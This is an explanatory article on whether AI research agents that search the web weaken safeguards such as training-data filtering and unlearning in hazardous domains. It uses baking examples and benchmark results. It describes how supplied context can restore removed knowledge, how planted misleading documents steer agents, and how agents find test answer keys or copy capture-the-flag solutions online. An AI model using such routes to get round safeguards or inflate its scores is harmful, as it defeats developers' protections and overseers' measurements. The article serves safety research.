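# AI agents that research and fill their own knowledge gaps in hazardous domains

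## How an AI can use knowledge it never memorised

A research agent is an AI model that plans a set of searches, reads the results, searches again and writes up its findings. Companies often sell these agents as "deep research" products, such as the one described in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). They raise a particular safety question in hazardous domains, where knowledge can help someone do great harm. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks among these domains.

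Developers guard against misuse in these fields partly by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model and partly by training the model not to share it. A model that can look things up relies less on what it learned in training. The remaining protection then depends on what an agent can find, how well it can use that information, and how much of the necessary know-how anyone has written down.

### Weights and context

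A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from those weights without looking anything up. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Isabelle Augenstein (2026) points out that this knowledge is incomplete, goes out of date, and is expensive to correct by retraining.

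A model can also use text that it receives only while working. This text, called the context, consists of the user's question, the conversation so far and any supplied documents. As the model reads the context, it computes intermediate values called activations, and every word it produces depends on them. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls this second store activation memory. The model can use a fact in the context to answer a new question without any change to its weights.

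Retrieval means fetching outside text and placing it in the context. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the technique its usual name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of up to 100 words and built a search component to pick out the few that best matched a question. The system joined each chosen passage to the question, and a language model wrote the answer from the two together. In one version of the method, for a question *x*, an answer *y* and retrieved passages *z*,

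p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The sum runs over the retrieved passages, so an answer scores highly when a well-matched passage makes it likely. Replacing the Wikipedia index with a newer one changes what the system can answer, with no retraining. Lewis and colleagues also contrast closed-book systems, which answer from the weights alone, with open-book systems, which may consult a text. Researchers now use the same terms for tests taken without or with a text that contains the answer.

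A model can have the right page in its context and still answer wrongly. Augenstein notes that models often ignore a supplied passage when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

### One cycle of a research agent

The 2020 system searched once for each question, whereas a research agent searches repeatedly, and each search depends on what the earlier ones found. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these systems, divides the work into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes designs converging on much the same loop.

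Suppose a baker moves from the coast to a mountain town and bakes their usual loaf. The dough rises quickly and then collapses, and the bread comes out dry and heavy. The baker asks an agent what went wrong and what to change.

The agent starts by planning how to split the request into smaller questions: what altitude does to yeast dough, whether it also affects flour, which effect fits a loaf that collapses, and what corrects it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product in which a lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory, so that the plan isn't lost if a long job overflows the context. The lead agent then gives parts of the job to other agents, which search at the same time.

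The agent then writes a search query. By default, agents tend to write long, specific queries that return few results, so Anthropic's engineers prompt them to start with short, broad ones and narrow down later. A broad query about bread and altitude might return Colorado State University Extension's *Baking at Elevation*. The page explains that air pressure falls with height, which makes dough rise too fast, and that dough that rises too far can make a heavy, dry or collapsed loaf. It suggests using less yeast, letting the dough rise a second time, slowing the rise in the refrigerator, adding more liquid where a dry climate has dried the flour, and using flour with at least 12% protein.

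The agent now has to notice that a figure is missing. The Colorado advice is to watch the dough carefully, but it gives no figure for how much sooner the dough will be ready. This is a knowledge gap, a fact the agent needs for the task but does not yet have, so it runs a narrower search. That second search might find New Mexico State University Extension's *Bread Baking 101*, which puts the rise at as much as 25% to 50% faster at altitude. If that means the rate of rising, dough that needs an hour at sea level would be ready in 40 to 48 minutes. The agent may still have no figure for how much to cut the yeast, in which case it can search a third time or tell the baker that it did not find one.

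Much of the difficulty lies in spotting such gaps. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang, 2026) treats this as a decision, after every search, whether to answer, search again or decline. Incomplete evidence can easily look complete. For example, deciding which of two films came out first takes both release dates, but pages that name both films and date only one may seem sufficient. Zhang's procedure uses the question to work out which facts the answer requires and which of them must hold together. It searches for each fact separately, and if any remains unsupported, it withholds the answer and names the missing fact. This method would help with the bread up to a point, but no web page records how sticky this baker's dough was. Some gaps can be filled only by asking the user or having someone go and look.

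Researchers can grade how well an agent tracks the progress of its searches separately from its final answer. The rubric in *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives one mark for recognising what the searches have found and another for identifying what is still missing. An agent also earns the second mark if it correctly concludes that nothing is missing.

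Once the lead agent determines that it has enough information, it writes a report. In Anthropic's system, a separate agent then links the report's claims to specific places in the sources. The baker receives a cause, some remedies and the pages they came from. None of those facts had to be in the model's weights beforehand, but the model did need enough general knowledge to generate sensible questions and interpret the sources.

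### What a search can reach

Fixing the loaf is a small case of troubleshooting, which means working out why a procedure failed and what to change. Written facts help the baker with part of this. The rest takes tacit knowledge, which is know-how that nobody has written down or that depends on physical skill or is shared within working groups. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, by the sociologist Harry Collins, divides it into relational, somatic and collective knowledge, according to what keeps people from putting it into words.

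Relational tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been. Somebody may be keeping it secret, or an expert may not realise that a newcomer needs to hear it, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". A mountain baker who has always mixed a wetter dough, for example, may never think to mention it. Collins first encountered this kind of knowledge in the early 1970s, when he studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. Much of what they had to learn from one another was relational. A model can find such knowledge by searching once someone has written it down publicly, even in an old forum thread or an obscure footnote. A search can't find a secret that has been kept or a trick nobody has recorded, though the model may be able to infer the trick from related facts.

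Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle or feel when dough has been kneaded enough. Collins thinks people could in principle make this knowledge explicit too, but reading a description does not train the hands. A baker who searches for tips or pictures of good dough still has to practise.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. Collins again uses the example of a master baker. He argues that machines can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a finished loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the 2010 book in which Collins set out the scheme, explains that for Collins this knowledge sits in society and individuals live off it like parasites. Collins sees no way to write it down with present understanding,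 though he allows that a future discovery might provide one. On his account, then, an AI could not find this knowledge by searching. However, he was writing before large language models, and a model trained on much of a community's writing may have absorbed some of its standards, though experiments would be needed to show how much.

Real work usually draws on all three kinds together, so it is easy to misjudge how much of the necessary knowledge a set of instructions contains. In *The bread-making machine*, Collins and Ribeiro (2007) examined a well-known claim that a home bread machine and its manual contained a master baker's tacit knowledge. They made bread with and without a machine, analysed the actions involved, and concluded that the machine mimicked only a few of the baker's actions and that the rest of its success came from what other people contributed. Readers can make the same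 mistake about a research agent's report. Its instructions may work for someone with practical training but fail for someone without it, and the text alone will not show whether that training is needed.

### Safeguards on the weights and on the text

Developers usually protect a model in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a safety-trained model combined with input filters, output filters and content monitors. Some layers change the model's weights, while others check the text passing in and out. This difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that external safeguards on such models are trivial to disable, so lasting protection has to be in the weights. A knowledge-based safeguard of either kind keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model or out of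 its answers.

**Pretraining data filtering** means using keyword lists or automated classifiers to find documents on chosen subjects and remove them before the model is trained. The Frontier Model Forum sees two problems with this. Much of the biology that could help an attacker also helps people develop vaccines, so a broad filter makes the model worse at legitimate work. A model may also reconstruct some of the missing material from the harmless documents that remain.

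**Unlearning** changes a model's weights after training so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. One approach is to overwrite the unwanted material with further training. Unlearning began as a privacy tool for people who wanted their data removed from a model. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exact from inexact unlearning. Exact unlearning produces a model guaranteed to be statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without the chosen data, while inexact unlearning approximates that result with less computation. In hazardous fields, the target is a subject rather than a list of documents, so it is much harder to define what to remove.

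**Refusal training** also changes the weights, but it doesn't remove the knowledge. Developers train the model on examples of declining harmful requests, then reward the responses that human raters or another AI system prefer. The Frontier Model Forum says this changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities. If developers train too heavily for refusal, the model starts declining ordinary medical questions.

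**Circuit breaking** also changes the weights, to alter the model's internal activations. Training pushes the activations for texts on forbidden topics away from the pattern that would normally lead to a useful answer, while keeping those for ordinary texts close to what they were. The model's output should then break down when a forbidden topic comes up, whether or not the model would have refused.

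A **classifier** is a separate model that reads the user's input, the main model's output or both, and estimates how likely the text is to break a policy. A linear probe is similar, but reads the main model's activations instead of its words. The system can block the reply, end the session or send the exchange to a human reviewer if the estimate is above a set threshold. Some classifiers check an answer while the main model is still writing it. A lower threshold catches more dangerous text but also stops more harmless requests. The pages a research agent retrieves also enter the context, so developers have to decide whether a classifier should read those as well.

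### Measuring what an AI adds

Uplift is how much better people do with an AI than with the other resources they would have, so its size depends heavily on the comparison. Suppose 60 of 100 novices bake a sound loaf at altitude with a research agent, while 20 of 100 do so from memory. The agent seems to add 40 percentage points. But if 50 of another 100 novices succeed with ordinary web access and no AI, because they can find the advice from Colorado and New Mexico online, then the agent's uplift is 10 points and the web accounts for the other 30.

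That third group is an internet-only control. It matters especially for research agents because they read largely the same web as everyone else. An agent can add persistence in searching, better selection and an explanation fitted to the user's problem. If its users were compared with people who had neither the agent nor the internet, the benefit of web access would be wrongly attributed to the agent. Keeping the control group free of AI takes some care, now that ordinary search engines show AI-written answers above their results.

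Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers also use written tests. One widely used test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024. The questions cover knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge, as a proxy for it. Researchers use the scores to judge how much hazardous knowledge a model has and whether unlearning has removed it.

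## Why search may defeat safeguards that rely on ignorance

A low WMDP score after unlearning is evidence that a model can no longer recall hazardous knowledge unaided, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model could do with a relevant document in its context. Shumailov and colleagues argue that a model can regain unlearned capabilities when the missing information is supplied in context, an effect they call "ununlearning". The argument applies to both pretraining data filtering and unlearning, because both rely on the model's ignorance.

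### The ununlearning argument

They illustrate this with a model that has learned six basic features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. A developer wants to prevent anyone from using the model to reason about tigers, and removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The developer has to keep "big" and "striped" because the concept of a zebra depends on them, and also keeps "cat". If a user then tells the model that a tiger is a big striped cat, it can reason about tigers again.

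The argument has three premises:

1. At best, unlearning produces a model equivalent to one that never saw the removed material.
2. A capable model can pick up a new concept or task from a description in its context, an ability known as in-context learning.
3. The knowledge needed to understand that description remains in the model, because permitted work depends on it.

Even a perfectly unlearned model can therefore act as if it had never forgotten. If M is the original model, M′ the unlearned one and X the removed knowledge, then M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X). The same applies to filtering the training data, which produces a model that never saw the material. Removing knowledge therefore doesn't limit what a model can do. Shumailov and colleagues infer that developers still need content filtering to continually catch attempts to reintroduce the knowledge through the model's context. They expect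 these filters to be imperfect too, because whether a passage is dangerous can depend on where it appears.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view from law and policy in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. They imagine a model retrained without one person's records. Someone enters that person's address and demographic details, and the model combines them with patterns learned from similar people to infer the person's health. Barez, Fu and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) that after unlearning, a model may also rebuild the missing knowledge from harmless knowledge it retains, so sometimes nobody has to supply it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) mentions a harmless case in which researchers could still draw basic French out of a model through its context, despite filtering.

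The second premise is the easiest to test by experiment, and it does not hold for every unlearned model. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on profiles of fictitious authors, applied six inexact unlearning methods, and then asked about these people with the answer included in the prompt. The methods cut performance by 13% to 100%, and some models produced only gibberish. Peng and colleagues think that penalising a model for producing certain content also suppresses its use of that content when it appears in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues had expected imperfect unlearning to make the problem worse, but in this experiment it reduced the problem.

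Peng and colleagues regarded this as damage and repaired it by adding a term to the training objective that rewards correct use of supplied text. This raised average scores from 0.54 to 0.98 on one model and from 0.62 to 0.97 on the other, while the models still recalled little unaided. A developer removing hazardous knowledge would presumably want to leave the damage unrepaired. But the experiment used only harmless data and does not show how long such suppression would last in a hazardous field.

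### What an agent needs to fill a gap

In the original argument, an adversary supplies the missing text and so has already done most of the research. The user of a research agent may not know what is missing. In that case, the agent has to notice the gap, write a query, reach a source that contains the answer, judge that source correctly and apply what it read.

Current products vary considerably in how well they **notice a gap**. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave commercial models 200 questions about news that probably postdated their training and 200 general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 others. Mistral Small searched on about 20% of the news questions, and often replied that it lacked the information. The two better products did worse when a question lacked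 a cue such as a year or the word "recent". On a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching and then answering correctly, they scored 0.83–0.85 with such a cue and 0.57–0.58 without one. A question that exposes a gap in long-established technical knowledge would usually lack such a cue.

Models have some sense of their own limits. *Search2Skill* (2026) reports that four models chose to search 27 to 36 percentage points more often on science questions they went on to get wrong than on those they got right. Training can weaken that sense. In *BAPO* (2026), reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, made search agents more accurate on complex questions but worse at recognising when they had reached their limits.

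Writing a search query requires some of the field's vocabulary. The mountain baker's complaint already contained the words "bread" and "altitude". Someone who doesn't know the name of a problem has to describe its symptoms and hope that a page links them to the name. But a broad first search often turns up the right terms for a second one.

**A reachable source** has to exist, and no improvement in the agent can create one where the know-how is secret or unrecorded.

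**Judging a source** has proved hard for agents. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 100 research tasks, devised a false conclusion for each, and added realistic documents supporting it to the pages an agent could retrieve. Without these documents, the agents never endorsed the false conclusion in their reports. A single document raised the average rate of endorsement to 54.7%, and its position in the search results made little difference. The study used only documents that five models with search tools had all identified as misleading when asked to check them. Three of those models also ran the open-source agents in the experiment, so those agents' models were capable of spotting the problem. Telling the agents to verify their evidence reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. In *DRNOISE* (2026), the accuracy of an agent running GPT-5.4 fell by 48 percentage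 points when its document collection included misleading material.

Finally, the agent has to **apply what it read**. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 expert-written documents containing new knowledge, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for an unfamiliar product, and 1,899 tasks that depended on them. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The most common errors were ignoring or misusing the document's contents.

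Those scores understate how much the models learned, because a solution had to satisfy every item on its checklist, and the checklists averaged 16.6 items. A model that met each item 92% of the time, independently, would complete only about a quarter of the tasks. The models date from 2025, so current models would probably score higher.

### An invented example

The same compounding applies to an agent with several gaps to fill. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the baker's project fails if any of six facts is missing, and the model lacks all six. The agent fills each gap with probability 0.9, roughly what follows if each of the five conditions holds 98% of the time. Suppose also that some versions of the project need two tacit skills, such as judging by feel when dough is properly kneaded and shaping it, and that a novice gets each right with probability 0.3.

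| Invented case | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Six facts at 0.9 each | 0.9⁶ | 0.53 |
| Six facts at 0.99 each | 0.99⁶ | 0.94 |
| Six facts at 0.99, two items of know-how at 0.3 | 0.99⁶ × 0.3² | 0.085 |
| The same, with five tries at each item of know-how | 0.99⁶ × (1 − 0.7⁵)² | 0.65 |
| The same, with five tries at both items together | 0.99⁶ × (1 − 0.91⁵) | 0.35 |

A modest increase in the chance of getting each fact right greatly increases the chance of getting them all right. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the general rule. If every step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps an agent can complete with overall probability s is ln(s)/ln(p). If each fact counts as one step, an agent has an even chance of getting between six and seven facts all right at p = 0.9, and about 69 at p = 0.99.

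Better search does little to supply the know-how, however. Even with flawless search, the baker would have only a 0.09 chance of getting both the kneading and the shaping right at the first attempt. Practice helps far more, provided the baker can recognize failure. If the baker can tell after each try which of the two went wrong, five tries at each raise the overall chance to 0.65. If the baker can tell only that the loaf is ruined, both have to be right in the same try, and the chance is 0.35. If the baker can't tell a good loaf from a bad one, the extra tries add nothing. Troubleshooting therefore matters a great deal in this example, and an agent that gave good advice on it could help even if it couldn't teach the skill.

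Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the agent finds or misses each fact independently, but the misses may share a cause. Suppose half of all projects concern well-documented subjects, where the agent finds every fact, and half concern obscure ones, where it finds each fact with probability 0.8. The average chance of finding a given fact is still 0.9, but the chance of finding all six rises from 0.53 to 0.63.

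Shared causes also make repeated tries less useful. If a 0.3 chance of success means that three novices in ten always succeed and the other seven always fail, five tries are no better than one. AI agents show a similar pattern. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of agents that attempted the same tasks several times for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent.

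An agent's chance of failing may also change as a task goes on. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that METR's earlier results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Ord's later *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concluded that the failure rate probably falls as the agent proceeds. Zhao shows that success rates across tasks of different lengths can't establish whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as a falling rate.

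Adding steps to a task can make the earlier steps harder. In four experiments, Zhao asked models to carry out either a short sequence of steps or one twice as long that began the same way. Accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the longer version in all four, and the longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total and planted mistakes in the record of their earlier answers, which made further mistakes more likely. This effect was mostly absent in models that reason at length before answering. An agent may also find and correct its own errors, which the simple multiplication doesn't account for. The figures in the table could therefore be too high or too low.

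### The claim about every domain at once

A developer can filter training data one subject at a time, leaving a model ignorant of one hazardous field and well informed about the next. Search is a single skill that works on any subject with a written record. This is why a capable research agent might weaken ignorance-based safeguards in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology and cybersecurity together. Set out in full, the argument is:

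1. In each hazardous field, the safeguard protects only to the extent that the model lacks knowledge a harmful task needs.
2. One general skill lets a model obtain missing knowledge in any field where the five conditions hold.
3. Research agents have that skill.
4. The five conditions hold in every hazardous field.

If all four premises are true, the safeguards weaken in every field at once, but without the fourth, they weaken only in fields where the conditions hold. The fourth premise is about the fields as much as the agents, so testing search skill alone cannot establish it.

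Noticing gaps and framing queries are the most general of the five abilities. Training on harmless questions should improve both in every field, but they also depend on background knowledge, and a filter may have removed more of that in some fields than in others. Whether a reachable source exists depends entirely on what a field's practitioners published and what they kept secret. Judging sources is partly general, since an agent can make a habit of checking them in any field, but checking is easier where reliable sources agree or the agent can run a quick test.

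The difficulty of applying what an agent has read probably varies most between fields. An agent working on software can run its code and see at once whether it failed, while laboratory work needs equipment, trained people and time. The type of knowledge matters even within a subject. Dou and colleagues tested models on two groups of legal tasks, and the models did much better at applying explicit rules than at giving advice that called for professional judgement, by more than 25 percentage points in one case. Developers' reports on deployed systems show more directly how much the hazardous fields differ.

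Another invented example illustrates the possible effect of such differences. Suppose a task in one field requires eight written facts, while a task in another requires six written facts and the same two items of know-how as before, with one try at each. If a new agent raises the chance of finding each fact from 0.9 to 0.99, the chance of success rises from 0.43 to 0.92 in the first field and from 0.048 to 0.085 in the second. The agent weakens both safeguards immediately, but the chance of success rises by 49 percentage points in the first field and by less than 4 in the second.

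### Three objections

People can also search the web without an agent, so the agent may add little. Suppose, using the same invented figures, that a person finds each fact with probability 0.9 alone and 0.99 with an agent. The agent then helps a lot if success depends on collecting many scattered facts, and little if it depends mainly on hands-on skill. Only trials with an internet-only control can show which is true of a real task. But if people can easily find the knowledge themselves, removing it from a model never protected much.

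A second objection is that ignorance hinders search. A model that knows little about a field may overlook a gap, lack the terms for a query or trust a bad source. This is plausible, and it is the best reason to think that filtering still has some effect on an agent with web access. But the agents tested by Zhu and colleagues accepted claims that their own models could identify as false when asked to check, so ignorance was not the main cause of those errors. Ignorance may even help in one respect, because a filtered model has less knowledge that could contradict a page and so may be less likely to ignore it, whether the page is right or wrong.

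A developer could try to make searching harder by filtering more of the training data, so that the model also lacks the background needed to frame queries and assess answers. But the model needs the same background to help with medicine and ordinary research.

The third objection is that a safeguard is worth having for the cost and delay it adds, even if a determined user may get past it. Filtering does seem to impose both on people who try to retrain a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, then tried to train the knowledge back in using up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (word fragments). *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes the filtered model as ten times more robust to such retraining than the best safeguards added after training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that leading developers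 increasingly filter their data. Bogen and colleagues also expect unlearning to bring limited benefits, and Barez and colleagues see a place for it among other protections.

This objection is largely right, but a model that resists retraining may still use information it reads. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use the missing knowledge when it appeared in their context. How much filtering delays an agent with web access depends on how quickly the agent can find a good page, which may take only minutes for well-documented facts.

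Filtering could still help in another way when the developer hosts the model, because a model that has to look up a dangerous fact sends queries and receives pages that a classifier can check. A model that has memorised the fact can produce it with no outward sign until the answer appears. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the classifier, and filtering then adds only the delay of the search.

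## Tests of how well research agents find missing facts

The claim that search weakens safeguards in every field at once assumes that research agents have a general skill at finding missing knowledge. Researchers measure this skill almost entirely with harmless questions about subjects such as old television series and published biology. Agents have improved very quickly on these tests, but part of a high score can come from memory or a leaked answer key.

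### How OpenAI trained its agent

In February 2025, OpenAI released its deep research model, built from an early version of o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI trained the deep research model with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks it had created for that purpose. The model learned to search, click, scroll, read files, and run short programs for calculations and graphs. It also learned to go through many websites to find one piece of information or write a full report.

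Some of the tasks had a known answer, and others were open-ended and came with a rubric listing what a good response should contain. A second reasoning model graded each response against the answer or the rubric, and training made the behaviour that led to high scores more likely.

Grading the outcome in this way rewards any behavior that leads to a good result. If a narrower second query tends to recover a missing fact, the model learns to write more such queries without being told to, and this habit should help in other subjects too. But the same grading also rewards an agent that guesses the answer from memory and then looks it up to confirm it.

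### BrowseComp

The best-known test of search is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI published in 2025. Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025) explain in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* that each question's writer started with a person, place or thing, chose several properties that together fitted nothing else, and asked what had all of them. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series with one actor who was born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father spent more than three decades in law enforcement.

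Anyone who has the title can check it quickly, but finding it takes much longer because a solver has to propose candidates and rule them out one by one. The question writers made sure that another person could not answer within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT and an early version of deep research also failed.

Most of the systems in OpenAI's original tests scored below 10%, and the best, a specialised agent with a large computing budget, reached about 50%. Allabadi and colleagues then tried 60 of the questions on an open-source agent and on products from Anthropic and Google, and none of the three answered any of them. The open-source agent wrote one query and read the top result. After the researchers rebuilt it to split each question into smaller ones, search for each in turn and add new ones as evidence came in, it answered 10% of the 60.

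By September 2026, the best agents were scoring close to the maximum on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Teams of agents score even higher. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' documents, Claude Mythos 5 scores 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as several working together.

Newer models also use fewer tokens to search. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model scored 86.9% using about 226,000 tokens per question, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 used 1.11 million to score 83.7%.

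### How much of the score is search

An agent that already remembers the answer to a question can give it without finding anything. To estimate how often this happens, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on BrowseComp with no tools and no reasoning stage, and it scored 24.0%. Some of the replies were long and worked through the options from general knowledge. Among the short replies, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper bound on the share of answers the model had memorised.

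*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removes most of this advantage. Its 335 questions each depend on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the test was built, so a model is unlikely to have seen it in training. *ScholarSearch* (2025) instead uses academic questions that models rarely answer from memory. The table compares these two tests with BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, many from specialist academic fields.

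| Test | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Claude Mythos Preview | 24.0% | 86.9% |
| LiveBrowseComp | GPT-5.4 | under 2% | 43.2% |
| ScholarSearch | GPT-4o | 3.6% | 18.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |

These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of search, because Mythos Preview could also run code in both of its runs with search, and the GPT-4o that searched was a separate version of the model. In the two Mythos Preview rows, the gain from tools on BrowseComp equals 83% of what the model had missed without them, compared with 18% on Humanity's Last Exam. Search seems to help most when the obstacle is a missing fact, and much less when the question mainly requires expert reasoning.

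ScholarSearch also gives evidence on whether search works equally well across subjects. With search, GPT-4o's score rose from 1.7% to 18.6% on science and engineering and from 5.7% to 19.1% on social sciences and humanities. The two scores with search are about the same, as one would expect if searching is a general skill, although the gap without search came to only a few questions.

Agents often guess an answer from memory and then search to check it. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries drew on the model's own reasoning rather than on a page it had retrieved.

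A further experiment shows that this method can be fragile. The researchers gave agents BrowseComp questions and a fixed collection of documents, after removing everything that supported the right answer. They counted a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. Six models solved an average of 26.1% of the questions from memory alone, but 6.2% when they could search the altered collection. The remaining documents included plausible but wrong leads, and searching apparently led the agents to abandon correct answers they would otherwise have given.

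These results support the objection that ignorance hinders search. All eleven models in *LiveBrowseComp* scored 14 to 36 percentage points lower on its questions than on BrowseComp. A separate group of people using only web search solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old, so the models' lower scores are probably due mostly to the loss of useful memories. However, the models lacked only recent details and still knew a good deal about films, games and software in general. A model whose developers had filtered out a whole technical subject would have less to guess from, and its search might suffer more.

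Even so, eight of the eleven agents beat the 31% that people scored on the new questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, because the test excludes any question that one of three human checkers solved within half an hour, but not questions that agents found easy.

### Finding one result in the scientific literature

BrowseComp covers many subjects, but a technical gap is often a single detail in a research paper. LitQA2, from the research organisation FutureHouse, comes closer to testing whether agents can find such details. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes its 248 multiple-choice questions, which experts wrote about obscure intermediate findings in very recent papers. Each answer had to appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. The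 writers dropped any question that a person or an existing AI system could answer from another source.

FutureHouse used the test to develop an agent called PaperQA2. The agent turns the question into a keyword search, splits the papers it finds into passages and ranks the passages. A language model then summarises each of the top passages and scores its relevance, and the most relevant summaries go into the context for the final answer. The agent can change its keywords and search again if it finds too few relevant papers, or it can follow citations to and from a promising paper. It may also reply that it has insufficient information.

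PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of all questions correctly and declined 21.9%. It was right on 85.2% of the questions it answered. Nine people who held or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science took parts of the same test. They had about a week, could use any online tools and their institutions' journal subscriptions, and were paid for each correct answer. They got 67.7% of all questions right, which is not significantly different from the agent's score, but they were right on only 73.8% of the questions they answered, so the agent's advantage came from declining questions selectively.

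Skarlinski and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Accuracy fell significantly when the agent had to follow a fixed sequence of steps and could no longer revise its search, even though its best runs averaged only 1.26 searches per question. Summarising the passages with a strong model improved the results greatly, but summarising them with some weaker models gave worse results than using no summaries. Reading more papers helps only if the agent can understand them well enough. All but one of the systems that retrieved papers beat leading models of the time working from memory.

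The researchers wrote 101 of the questions after most of the engineering was finished, to check that they had not just tuned the agent to their own test. The agent's accuracy on these did not differ significantly from its accuracy on the earlier 147.

### Answer keys on the web

A browsing agent can sometimes find a test's answers online instead of solving the problems, which researchers call contamination. The term used to mean that test questions were in a model's training data, which developers could prevent by excluding those questions. OpenAI points out that excluding them is no longer enough once a model can browse, because any public material may reveal the answer, including rubrics, corrected code and online discussions of the test.

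OpenAI's main example is the capture-the-flag contest, a hacking exercise in which a competitor breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a hidden piece of text called the flag. Published solutions exist for some of these exercises, and a browsing model can copy the flag from one. Other cases are harder to judge. A model may come across a partial solution or the exercise's source code without looking for it. It may also look for a solution and find only discussions of different exercises. OpenAI does not think this last case should count as contamination. Its remedies are to block sites that contain answers, use classifiers to estimate how much browsing has affected a score, and write new tests that it never publishes.

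An agent that copies a flag from a web page has filled a knowledge gap by searching, but the copied flag is no evidence that it can break into a system. Whether the flag should count depends on the risk being assessed. If the concern is an attack on a system that nobody has broken into before, no solution is online, so the flag should count for nothing. If someone has already carried out the task and described it publicly, a user who wants only the result benefits whether the agent worked it out or looked it up. A developer who blocks the answer pages measures skill more cleanly, but could underestimate what a user could obtain with an unrestricted agent.

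*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on six medical tests. It distinguished search results that merely pointed to the test's files, pages that contained the question without its answer, and pages that contained both. The researchers mainly studied Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-source agent whose every search they could inspect. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions that many websites have copied, the agent's searches turned up the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. On a question from another test, the agent found the answer on a homework-help page and abandoned its earlier line of reasoning.

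Only pages with the answer made much difference to the agent's scores. On MedMCQA, it scored 97.5% where it had found the answer, 61.7% where it had found only the question, and 87.3% overall. Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. They assume that leaked and unleaked questions are equally hard, which may not be true, and their detector may have missed some leaks. They found the same behaviour in a commercial product, Gemini Deep Research, which visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from MedQA, another medical exam set.

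The leaks seem to matter less on BrowseComp. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in a run of Claude Opus 4.6 with several agents, blocked the pages responsible and reran those questions. The agents still answered eight correctly, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the company now routinely blocks known sources of leaks, and the model scored 84.7% with those sources blocked.

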